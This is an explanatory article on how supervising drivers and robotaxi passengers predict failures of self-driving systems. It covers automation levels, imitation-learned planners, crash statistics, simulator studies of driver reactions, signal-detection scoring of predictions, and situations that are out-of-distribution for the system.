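# How people predict when self-driving systems will fail in unfamiliar road situations, and why it is hard

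## Self-driving systems and the people who have to judge them

A self-driving system is the software and sensors that steer, brake and accelerate a car, with or without a person supervising. The two main forms now on public roads are assistance packages in privately owned cars, which handle most of the car's motion while the owner watches, and robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Both sometimes fail, meaning that they behave in a way that is unsafe or plainly wrong for the situation, such as colliding with something or stopping needlessly in the middle of the road. People who use these cars therefore have to predict where the system will fail. How much that prediction matters depends on what the system leaves the person to do.

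### Three roles

The usual scale of automation comes from a standard that SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021, iTeh Standards edition) divides driving into steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but excludes choosing the destination. Six levels, from 0 to 5, specify how much of this work a feature does and who takes over when it cannot continue. The levels apply to features rather than cars, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 once the driver switches the feature off. They also describe what each party is supposed to do, so a driver who has stopped watching the road still counts as the driver.

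A Level 2 feature controls both steering and speed, but it responds to only some of the objects and events around the car, so the driver must watch the road and take over when the system errs. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* lists among the driver's duties deciding whether it is appropriate to switch the feature on, and taking over the whole driving task immediately whenever necessary. Drivers can do both better if they can predict when the feature will fail. For the simulator study in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023), car-industry experts picked ordinary situations in which current systems typically stop working: bends, erased lane markings, traffic jams and fog. In a sharp bend, the steering function may return control to the driver while speed control stays on, so the driver has to know which of the two has been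 handed back. A driver who expects this can slow down, grip the wheel or switch the feature off before the bend.

At Level 3 the system does all of the driving while it is on. The person need not supervise it but must be ready to take over on request, and the standard has the system keep driving for "at least several seconds" after making the request. The standard gives the example of a feature for motorway traffic jams that reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and prompts the person to drive around it. Because the system is responsible for detecting its own limits, the person has less to predict, but prediction is still useful. The person still chooses when to switch the feature on, and someone who sees flashing lights ahead and suspects the car will not be able to cope can start preparing before the request comes.

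At Level 4, if the system cannot continue, it must also bring the car to a stable stop, for instance on the hard shoulder, without help from anyone inside. The person is a passenger and may have no controls. (Level 5 means the same ability without any restriction to particular conditions.) A robotaxi passenger who expects trouble can decline the trip or ask for help, but can do little else. Predicting failures mainly helps such passengers decide whether to get in and then interpret what the car does on the way.

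In the standard, "system failure" has a narrower meaning than failure does in everyday use. It covers malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working, but not the temporary lapses of Level 1 and 2 features that come from the limits of their design. In these lapses, the car does the wrong thing even though every component works as its makers intended. They are a large part of what a supervising driver has to foresee.

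### From sensors to steering

The classic self-driving system works in four stages. First, sensors record the surroundings, using cameras and, in many systems, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception software then describes the scene from this data, including the positions and speeds of other road users, the edges of the lanes and the state of the traffic lights. The planner uses this description, usually with a forecast of how other road users will move, to choose a path and a speed for the next few seconds. Control software then operates the steering, brakes and accelerator to follow that path. The cycle repeats many times a second.

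An error can enter at any stage, and the results may look much alike to a passenger. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, an essay by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, describes two incidents with different causes. In one, a robotaxi sank into wet concrete because of a perception error: its software had registered the concrete as drivable road. In the other, Slotkin was riding in a robotaxi that stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there after the light turned green. The dashboard screen showed that the car was tracking the dumpster as a stationary object, so the problem was apparently in choosing a way around it. A passenger who considered only whether the car had detected the dumpster would not have predicted this failure.

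Engineers can write a planner's rules by hand, but much of the recent work has the planner learn from recordings of human driving. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe the simplest and most common method, behaviour cloning. The training set consists of N pairs (s, a). Each s is a situation, given as sensor data or a bird's-eye map of the scene together with the car's own state. Each a is what the human driver did there, either as steering and pedal commands or as the next points on the car's path. The planner is a function π with adjustable parameters θ, and training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss

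L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(s_i), a_i),

where ℓ measures how far the planner's output lies from the human's action, for example as a squared difference.

Two properties of this formula matter for predicting what the planner will do. First, it is an average, so rare situations hardly affect it. If 20 out of a million recorded moments showed a flooded road, a planner could get all 20 wrong and still match the human 99.998% of the time. Second, the formula includes the driver's action but not the reason for it. A planner may learn to slow down where people did by relying on a feature of the scene that merely accompanied the real cause, and its ordinary behaviour would not reveal this. Once the planner drives by itself, each small departure from what a human would have done also leaves the car in a slightly different position. Enough of these departures can carry it into situations that the human drivers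 never got into, so it has no example of how to get out of them. Developers can counter these weaknesses with other methods, notably reinforcement learning, in which the planner practises in simulation and a score rewards good outcomes.

A modular system has separate software for perception, planning and control, with defined outputs passing between them. An end-to-end system replaces most or all of these modules with one large neural network, trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a path or control commands. Many designs fall between the two. After a modular system fails, an engineer can check whether the error was in perception's list of objects or in the plan. But the system discards any details the designers did not think to include in that list. An end-to-end system can use these details, such as a pedestrian's glance, but it may have no explicit list to inspect. For the person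 in the car, the picture on the dashboard may therefore be a poor guide to what determined the car's path.

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker says it is built. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes it as when and where a feature is specifically designed to function. A domain may be motorway traffic jams, or a single neighbourhood in good weather. It is a useful first guide to failure, because the maker doesn't claim that the system can drive outside it. But it is a coarse guide, because it specifies kinds of road and weather and cannot list every scene that might turn up there. The dumpster, for example, stood on an ordinary street inside the robotaxi's service area. Scenes inside the domain may also be out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from the training data in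 a way that matters to the system's behaviour.

### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the best-documented record and publishes its own crash statistics. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Regardless of fault, they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, about three where human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance.

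These figures come from Waymo, and the human injury rate is partly an estimate. Waymo raises that rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Company researchers published the method, with results at 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The gap is far too wide for these corrections to explain, and the serious-injury comparison makes no allowance for unreported crashes. The figures are limited more by what they cover. They exclude motorways, the cities get hardly any snow, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths alone. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

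The record also does not extend to other companies. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run robotaxis too, but Slotkin points out that federal rules require operators to report crashes and not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers enough detail for a comparison. Tesla's driverless fleet is also much smaller than Waymo's. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates it at about 1,000 vehicles.

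Far more people meet the technology as supervising drivers. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the best-known consumer system, is a Level 2 feature that steers and controls speed on city streets and motorways. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes how heavily some owners rely on it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system in April 2026 after more than a year and a half of testing, but stated in the same announcement that a car with it "is not self-driving". This was the first approval in Europe, where the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. On 20 November, Italy became the twelfth EU country to allow it, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) expects in its *Q&A* (2026) that member states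 may vote on EU-wide approval as early as 15 December.

The same system is under federal investigation in the United States. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes one inquiry into crashes in poor visibility and another, covering 2.88 million cars, into more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. No public figure for Full Self-Driving is comparable to Waymo's, and one would be hard to interpret because a human driver may have intervened during any mile.

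The middle role is the rarest. In spring 2026, Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* named Mercedes' Drive Pilot as the only Level 3 system available to American consumers, on certain roads in California and Nevada. Private owners may soon skip that role and become passengers in their own cars. Teslarati reports that in November Tesla let invited buyers near Austin order its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, for personal use.

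### Why a low failure rate does not settle the matter

Even when a system has only one injury crash in about 1.5 million miles, which is more than most people drive in a lifetime, predicting its failures still matters, partly because a low overall rate can hide situations in which it always fails. The overall failure rate is found by multiplying how often each kind of situation occurs by how often the system fails in it, then adding the results. Suppose that a certain kind of road closure turns up once in 100 million miles, and that the system mishandles it every time and injures someone. That adds 0.01 to a rate of 0.67 per million miles, too little for anyone reading the statistics to notice, but for the person in the car as it approaches the closure, failure is certain. This example is invented, but real failures have followed the same pattern. Slotkin writes that in June 2026 Waymo recalled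 the software on all its vehicles and suspended motorway driving after several of them entered sections closed for construction. In April, an empty Waymo vehicle had driven into floodwater in San Antonio.

Crash rates also miss failures that hurt nobody. When a power cut darkened the traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated the junctions as four-way stops and sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation before going on. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars stood at the junctions with their hazard lights on while other drivers honked and cut around them. The fleet got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that night without a crash or an injury. But many cars stalled for the same reason at the same time, which is a hazard of running the same software in every car, and anyone who needed to get across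 the city had a reason to want to predict it.

Still, a robotaxi passenger has less need to predict failures than people in the other two roles. Someone deciding between a Waymo and an average human driver on the same streets can do well by comparing average safety alone. The passenger could do little with a more detailed prediction anyway.

A supervising driver's predictions help keep the failure rate low. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99 out of 100, so that one error gets through every 100,000 miles. If the system improves to one error every 10,000 miles, but the driver has come to expect no errors and catches only nine out of ten, one still gets through every 100,000 miles. How much less vigilant real drivers become is an empirical question, but some decline is plausible because, as Monsaingeon and colleagues note, people find it hard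 to keep watching when little happens.

Drivers also cannot count on a warning. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reviews nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's system was driving in conditions such as sun glare or airborne dust. The system relies on cameras alone. In these crashes, it either did not detect that its view had deteriorated or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In several, it had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update to the software that checks for a degraded view might have made a difference in three of the nine. By that account, the driver's best protection in the other six would have been to notice the poor visibility and anticipate a failure.

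## Predicting a failure, noticing it and reacting to it

Suppose a supervising driver heads into low sun on a motorway with the system on. She may think that the cameras will work poorly and that the car could miss a stopped van. This judgement, made before anything has gone wrong, is a failure prediction. If she doesn't predict the failure, she may still notice it under way, when the van fills more and more of the windscreen and the car keeps its speed. In both cases she then has to brake early and hard enough to avoid the van.

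Predicting a failure, noticing it and reacting to it do not always go together. A driver can foresee the failure but brake too late, or miss every sign of it and still stop in time because his foot happened to be near the pedal. Studies often combine all three abilities in a single measurement, the time until the driver brakes or steers, which a simulator logs automatically. A slow reaction then has several possible causes, which call for different remedies. Teaching drivers where the system fails might improve their predictions, but it won't help a driver whose feet are tucked under the seat.

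### Failures without a warning

A failure is hardest to notice when it is silent, meaning that the system gives no warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, trace silent failures to a mismatch between the system's representation of the road and the road itself. The perception software has missed a hazard, or the planner has chosen a path that runs into one. The software then issues no takeover request, so the driver has to find the mistake alone, often within a few seconds.

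Some researchers use the term "silent failure" more narrowly. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) apply it only to malfunctions, not to the design limits declared in a car's manual. It makes sense to count both as silent failures because they look alike to the driver, but the driver could have read beforehand only about the declared limits.

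Drivers also get more warning of some hazards than others. In three of the six scenarios that Wang and colleagues built for their simulator, the hazard was hidden at first. One was a pedestrian behind a parked car, and the only clue was the car itself, which was visible from about 70 metres away. A driver who slows down for the parked car has predicted a hazard, as a careful driver would in any car. To predict a failure, the driver must also judge that the system will not brake if someone steps out.

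### Situation awareness and how to test it

Situation awareness is researchers' term for what a driver knows about the surroundings at a given moment. The standard definition, by the American engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. Perception means noticing the relevant things, such as a bag lying in the lane. Comprehension means understanding their significance, in this case that the bag is in the car's path and the car is not slowing. Projection means predicting what will happen next, here a collision in about three seconds.

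Failure prediction is a kind of projection, but it can reach much further ahead. Projection in the usual sense starts from things in view and covers the near future, whereas a driver can predict trouble in fog from the weather forecast before leaving home. Failure prediction also depends on the driver's mental model, the beliefs about how the system works that the driver uses to infer what it will do. A driver can see the bag, understand that it is in the way and still wrongly project that the car will steer around it.

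Endsley also devised the best-known test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. While a person drives in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the scene at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions about it. The experimenter might ask whether there was a vehicle in the left lane, whether it was catching up, and whether it would have been safe to change lanes five seconds later. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record, giving a score for each level, and the drive resumes.

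The method has known weaknesses. It tests memory along with awareness, and after the first freeze people may start watching for what they expect to be asked about next. To test failure prediction, the experimenter also has to ask about the car ("Will it brake for the cyclist?") and know what it would have done. An easier alternative is to have drivers rate their own awareness, as Wang and colleagues did. This doesn't interrupt the drive, but a driver who never noticed the bag doesn't know she missed anything and may rate her awareness highly.

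*Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a British government evidence review, reports that drivers have lower attention and situation awareness with Level 2 systems than in manual driving. For *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive along a city street in a University of Leeds simulator, sometimes by hand and sometimes hands-off with a Level 2 system. In each drive, three events turned into real hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Eye tracking showed, however, that drivers first looked at these hazards about equally early in both modes, though they reacted later with the system on. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, they reacted on average 0.58 seconds before the event became a real hazard when driving by hand, and 0.39 seconds after it did when the system was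 driving.

The most likely cause of that one-second delay is that people who are not already steering and using the pedals need longer to start. A wrong prediction is unlikely to explain it, because the experimenters had told everyone that the system could not respond to any hazard. The drivers did not look at the hazards late either, although eye tracking shows only where people looked, not how they interpreted what they saw.

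### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

An older set of experiments points to prediction instead. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each sat in a modified 2016 Volvo that drove itself around a test track near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the car in front swerved out of the lane, and either an inflatable dummy car or a full garbage bag stood about three seconds ahead. The object had also been briefly visible several seconds earlier, as the drivers came over a crest.

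In the first experiment, 30 drivers were told only in general terms to supervise the car. The car braked for a dummy by itself, so nobody could crash. More than a third of the drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, one was asleep when the dummy appeared, and only six steered.

In the second experiment, 16 drivers read a two-page manual on the system's limits and their duty to intervene. A dashboard message appeared whenever they looked away for too long. This time the car neither braked nor gave a warning at the end. Halfway through, the experimenters also made the car drift into the next lane, and six drivers let it. Fifteen minutes later, five hit the garbage bag.

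The third experiment prepared its 60 drivers much more thoroughly. They had half an hour of training, in most cases in a classroom some days before the test. The trainers told them that the car did not detect objects on the road, and showed a video about a driver having to brake or steer around one. All were reminded to watch the road, and half also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen crashed, nine of the 30 with the hands-on rule and seven of the 30 without it.

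Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed. The reminders did get people to watch the road. Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed the videos of these drivers and found that all but one had kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Some of those who crashed never touched the wheel.

Victor and colleagues therefore attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations. They argue that drivers who see an object act only if they believe the car will not deal with it, and that half an hour of smooth driving had led some people to believe that it would, regardless of what they had heard in the classroom. Almost all of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object.

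The timing supports this account. Pipkorn and colleagues compared 46 drivers who reported high trust with 26 who reported low trust. Both groups showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but the high-trust drivers typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group. If inattention alone explained the difference, the high-trust drivers should also have shown surprise later.

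The drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just driven into a garbage bag without reacting may well explain it by saying they trusted the car. A rating taken beforehand would be much better evidence of a prediction. Also, 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers did not crash, so something besides trust made a difference. Attention earlier in the drive may have been a factor. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed also seemed to be surprised later, though that difference was not statistically significant.

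Reaction times alone cannot show that a driver made a wrong prediction. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and Forcolin (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, studied adaptive cruise control, which normally slows down for the car ahead, in a simulator where it failed to slow down and gave no warning. Drivers braked later than they did with plain cruise control, which never slows down for other cars. In one mathematical model of the delay, drivers waited for the braking they expected, while in another they took in the evidence of an approaching car more slowly. Both models could reproduce the pattern. For the Gothenburg crashes, the evidence that drivers predicted wrongly therefore has to come from the interviews and the trust ratings, which on balance make a good case.

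The 28% figure should not be applied to real traffic, because the drivers knew they were in an experiment, with test staff in the back seat and soft objects in front. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had deliberately chosen not to intervene. The lasting finding is that fully instructed drivers with their eyes open and hands on the wheel can still do nothing. Having hands on the wheel may matter more when the steering itself goes wrong, since Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) found that drivers first steered after 3.7 seconds with hands on and 8.5 seconds with hands off.

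### A motorcycle on a collision course

A more recent experiment removed most of the uncertainty about whether the car would fail. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people from Delft University of Technology in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Their car kept a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way country road and had to overtake slower traffic, including two motorcyclists, while cars came the other way. In each of eight automated trials, the car's programmed path cut across one of the motorcyclists. No alarm sounded, and the car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver steered. The experimenters had told the drivers beforehand that the system was still in development, that it might lead to collisions and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

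Each person drove four trials in each of two steering modes. In shared control, the driver and the system both push on the steering wheel continuously, and the car follows the combined force. In traded control, the system steers alone until the driver pushes hard enough, then stops steering until the driver relaxes. Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations faster with shared control and stayed further from a collision. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because the researchers used a different signal in each mode to decide when a driver had reacted.

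Since every automated trial contained a failure, drivers who had been through two or three of them had good reason to expect another, but they didn't know which motorcyclist it would involve or when. The difference between the modes is therefore better evidence about noticing and reacting than about prediction. It suggests that the feel of the wheel can speed up a response even when drivers are already expecting a failure. Drivers reported having more control in trials where they had reacted later. George and colleagues suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like being in control than an early, small one. If so, drivers' sense of control is a poor measure of how well they supervise.

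### Scoring a prediction

Neither the Gothenburg nor the Delft drivers had to predict whether the car would fail. To score predictions, a researcher has to ask for them before the outcome and include situations that the system handles well, because otherwise a person who always predicts failure would get a perfect score.

Each prediction has one of four outcomes. A hit is a predicted failure that occurs, and a false alarm is a predicted failure that does not. A miss is a failure that the person did not predict, and a correct rejection is a correct prediction that the system will not fail. The hit rate is the share of failures that the person predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free situations in which the person predicted a failure.

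A high hit rate can come from good judgement or from mere jumpiness. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, offers a way to separate the two. Suppose that every scene gives the person some degree of suspicion, higher on average when the system is going to fail, but with a lot of overlap. The person predicts a failure whenever the suspicion passes a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both kinds of scene, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

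d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. This distance is the person's sensitivity. Someone with 80% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. A more nervous person with 95% hits and 32% false alarms has the same d′ and differs only in the threshold. If the predictions have nothing to do with what the car does, the two rates are equal and d′ is zero, however many failures the person "catches".

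False alarms can reveal a decline that is otherwise easy to overlook. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people pressed a button whenever they detected a hazard during a 40-minute drive. With a Level 2 system on, they became more likely to raise false alarms as the drive went on, and worse at telling hazards from harmless events. The experiment tested how well people judged the road rather than the system, but the same scoring works for both.

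Even good sensitivity gives disappointing results when failures are rare. Take 1,000 drives, 10 of which include a failure, and a person with the 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate from above:

| | System fails | System copes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person predicts a failure | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Person predicts no failure | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 warnings, or about 7%, are right. This is because failures are rare, not because the person has judged badly. Drives without a failure are 99 times as common as drives with one, so a 10% false-alarm rate produces far more false warnings than correct ones. For half of the warnings to be right at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.8%, which requires a d′ of about 3.2.

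In an experiment where the system fails half the time, 89% of the same person's warnings would be correct. That figure doesn't show how often a warning would be correct on the road. The percentage of all predictions that are correct is also a poor guide to how useful someone's predictions are. It is 90% in the table, but someone who never predicts a failure would score 99%.

Whether only 7% of warnings being correct is acceptable depends on how the driver responds to them. If she puts her hands on the wheel and watches the road more closely, catching 8 out of 10 failures justifies 99 needless moments of care. If she switches the system off each time, she may soon stop using it or start to ignore her own suspicions.

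A yes-or-no prediction also doesn't show how sure the person is. Researchers can instead ask for a probability and check its calibration. When a well-calibrated person gives a 70% chance of failure, the system fails about 70% of the time. If the person in the table felt 80% sure at every warning, she would be badly overconfident, since a calibrated figure would be about 7%. But someone who gives a 1% chance of failure before each of the 1,000 drives is perfectly calibrated and still cannot tell a dangerous drive from a safe one, so a study of failure prediction needs to report both calibration and sensitivity.

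### Why a takeover does not prove a failure

Once a driver takes over, nobody sees what the system would have done. It might have braked half a second later, so if researchers count takeovers instead of asking people, they can't assume that each one is a failure the driver foresaw or noticed.

In the first Gothenburg experiment, one driver steered away from the dummy car before the automatic braking began. Victor and colleagues had programmed the car to stop just short of the dummy, so there was no failure to prevent. On a public road, the record would have shown a takeover moments before an obstacle, and the driver might have believed that she had prevented a crash.

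A driver may sensibly intervene even when no collision would have followed, so an intervention does not by itself show that the system was about to fail. In half of the events that Lee and colleagues staged, the hazard never became real. In some, for example, a pedestrian walked up to the road and stopped half a metre short of it. Drivers sometimes slowed down or reacted in other ways anyway, and they reacted to these pedestrians more often when driving by hand than with the system on.

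Some takeovers have nothing to do with danger. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), Tesla drivers described accidentally switching the system off by pushing too hard on the wheel to show that their hands were on it. At other times, the system switched itself off because the driver seemed inattentive. It is just as hard to tell why a driver didn't take over, since they may have trusted the system, noticed nothing or understood the danger too late to act.

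In a simulator, researchers can fix the car's path in advance, as George and colleagues did, so that they know what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. For real drives, engineers can rerun the recorded scene in simulation without the driver's input, but they have to guess how everyone else on the road would have behaved. To study only prediction, researchers can show people a recording, stop it before the outcome, ask what the car will do and compare their answers with what it did. This works only if nobody intervened during the original drive, which rules out many of the most dangerous moments because someone usually intervened in them.

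## Situations unfamiliar to the system and situations unfamiliar to the person

A driver can usually tell when a road situation is new to her. Whether it is also new to the car depends on the car's training data, which she has never seen. The situations that are new to her only partly overlap with those that are new to the car, so her sense of what is unusual does not reliably predict where the car will fail.

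### What out-of-distribution means

A maker's recordings might contain a great many dry roads by day, fewer wet roads at night and no frozen roads at all. This mix is the training distribution. A situation is out-of-distribution for a system when the recordings contain practically nothing like it in the respects that affect what the system does. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, write this as a formula, using the term "corner case". Let P_D(x, y) be the probability, in the training set D, of a sensor reading x together with its correct label y. A new reading is a corner case if and only if

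P_D(x, y) ≈ 0.

A situation can be unfamiliar to the system because an otherwise familiar scene contains an unknown kind of object, such as an aeroplane on a city street, or because the whole image looks different, for instance in fog, even though the system knows every object in it. In practice, researchers compare images by the features that a neural network extracts from them, because no two camera images are identical and almost every one would count as unfamiliar if any difference from the training images were enough. Whether an image counts as unfamiliar therefore depends partly on which features the researchers choose.

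The definition refers to one model's data, so the same street can be familiar to one system and new to another. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six publicly released planners the same photographs of streets in Boston and Singapore. The photographs were out-of-distribution for four of the planners, but the developers of the other two had trained them on data from the same collection.

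Something can be common on the road and still be unfamiliar to the system. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, lists common things that a training set may lack, such as people wearing shorts in winter, or high-visibility vests if the makers kept their test cars out of construction zones. Makers can also collect or simulate examples of a rare event until the training set covers it, and by Schmidt and colleagues' definition it is then no longer a corner case. Rare events still make up much of what is missing, because there are so many different kinds. Koopman compares the problem to studying a million lottery tickets to learn about the payouts, when the sample would probably contain no top prize.

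A situation can also be difficult without being unfamiliar. A child who runs out from behind a parked car leaves little time to brake, even if the training set contains many such cases. Lists of corner cases have sometimes confused difficulty with unfamiliarity. Schmidt and colleagues point out that one earlier list, inspired by what people find difficult, included traffic jams as an anomaly, although BMW's and Daimler's Level 3 systems operated only in traffic jams.

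An adversarial input is an input designed to make a model err. It can lie very close to the training data, since attackers often look for a change too small for anyone to notice.

The operational design domain is different again, and its limits need not match those of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with software that recognises traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may never have learned it if it appears in only a few training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the training set covers, because of how the engineers set up the training.

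Hodge and colleagues call the badly learned sign out-of-distribution too. Koopman goes further and argues that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by a self-driving car shows that its training did not cover that situation well enough. The term is more useful if it refers only to situations that don't match the training data. If every error counts as out-of-distribution by definition, knowing that a situation is out-of-distribution cannot help anyone predict an error.

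Systems also fail in familiar situations. Yang and colleagues used 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path, from a collection that was out-of-distribution for only one of the six planners. They erased the pedestrian from each picture and compared the paths planned with and without the person. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of the pedestrian's position. With the pedestrian restored, the planner kept a clearly greater distance in only 15 of those cases (1.9%). The planners never drove, and most of the cases combined a photograph from a stationary car with an invented speed, which may have been unfamiliar too. But the result was similar at the recorded speeds, where the planner kept a clearly greater distance in one of 53 cases.

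### How small errors lead into unfamiliar situations

A planner trained by imitation can also drift into situations that the expert drivers it learned from never got into. If it ends up 30 centimetres too far to the left, it sees the lane from a position that an expert who stayed in the middle may never have been in. Its next action is then less reliable, and the drift can grow. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, describes how fast these errors can build up, following a proof by Ross and Bagnell.

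Suppose that the planner errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays where the expert went. In the worst case, one error takes the car out of that region and it drives badly for the rest of the trip. An error at the first of T steps then spoils all T of them, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is about

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2.

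Kieto's planner makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute. With one error in 100,000 decisions, the formula gives 7.2 bad steps in a one-minute drive. If the car recovered at once from every error, the figure would be 0.012. A drive twice as long would have four times as many bad steps, or twice as many if the car recovered at once.

Developers can teach a planner to recover in several ways. In a method called DAgger, they let the planner drive, ask the expert what to do in the positions it reaches, and add the answers to the training set. They can also disturb the expert's driving so that the recordings include corrections, or shift and rotate the camera images to imitate a car that is off course.

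The formula describes a worst case, and planners can do much better in practice. Kieto trained a small planner on about 3.3 hours of driving by a simulator's autopilot. It then drove in the simulator for hours without a collision, including on new routes, and sometimes recovered from large deviations. But it was alone on the road, and the simulator gave it the exact position of the lane. Its training drives also started slightly off centre, which may have accidentally taught it some recovery. These were Kieto's observations, not the results of a controlled test.

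Because of drift, people can't reliably predict failures just by looking at the road ahead. A car can take a bend well every morning and then get it wrong one day because it entered half a metre too far to one side, even though the bend seems the same to the driver.

### Familiar to the person, familiar to the system

Since a situation can be familiar or unfamiliar to the person, and familiar or unfamiliar to the system, there are four combinations:

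| | Familiar to the system | Unfamiliar to the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the person** | Following a lorry on a dry motorway by day | A pedestrian in a yellow raincoat, for software trained only in fair weather |
| **Unfamiliar to the person** | A visitor's first ride through a tangled junction that the robotaxi fleet crosses every day | A stop sign where cars wait for fighter jets to cross the road |

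The examples in the right-hand column come from Koopman, who has seen the jets at naval air stations. His team found the fault with yellow clothing in an early perception system. The system's makers had apparently not trained it in rain or near construction work.

The pedestrian in a raincoat is the most dangerous kind of case for a supervising driver, because nothing about the scene gives her reason to expect a failure. At the runway crossing, she is likely to be on her guard because the scene is strange to her too. At the tangled junction, a nervous visitor may expect a failure that never comes, and feel uneasy or take over needlessly. If the driver predicts failures by how odd a scene looks to her, she will miss the raincoat failure every time, and practice at spotting odd scenes will not help.

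The car may not warn her either. Koopman writes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations that their training did not cover, so a robotaxi may not ask its remote staff for help when it needs it. Situations that are ordinary to a person are also often common on the road. Thousands of people put on raincoats whenever it rains, but few drivers ever meet a fighter jet. All this is an argument rather than a measurement, because crash reports do not record what was in a system's training data, so nobody can use them to count the crashes in each cell.

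Drivers cannot work out which ordinary scenes are new to the car. Makers generally keep their training data private, and even if the data were public, an owner could not search millions of recordings for gaps. A gap may also be a new combination of familiar things, which a list of the objects in the recordings would not reveal. Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the car should wait until the worker turns it around. A training set may include many stop signs, poles and pedestrians but not the scene with the construction worker.

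The situations a system can't handle also change. After an update, a car may cope with raincoats, and its owner may not find out. More data does not guarantee a fix, though. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

### Can anyone read a failure off the scene?

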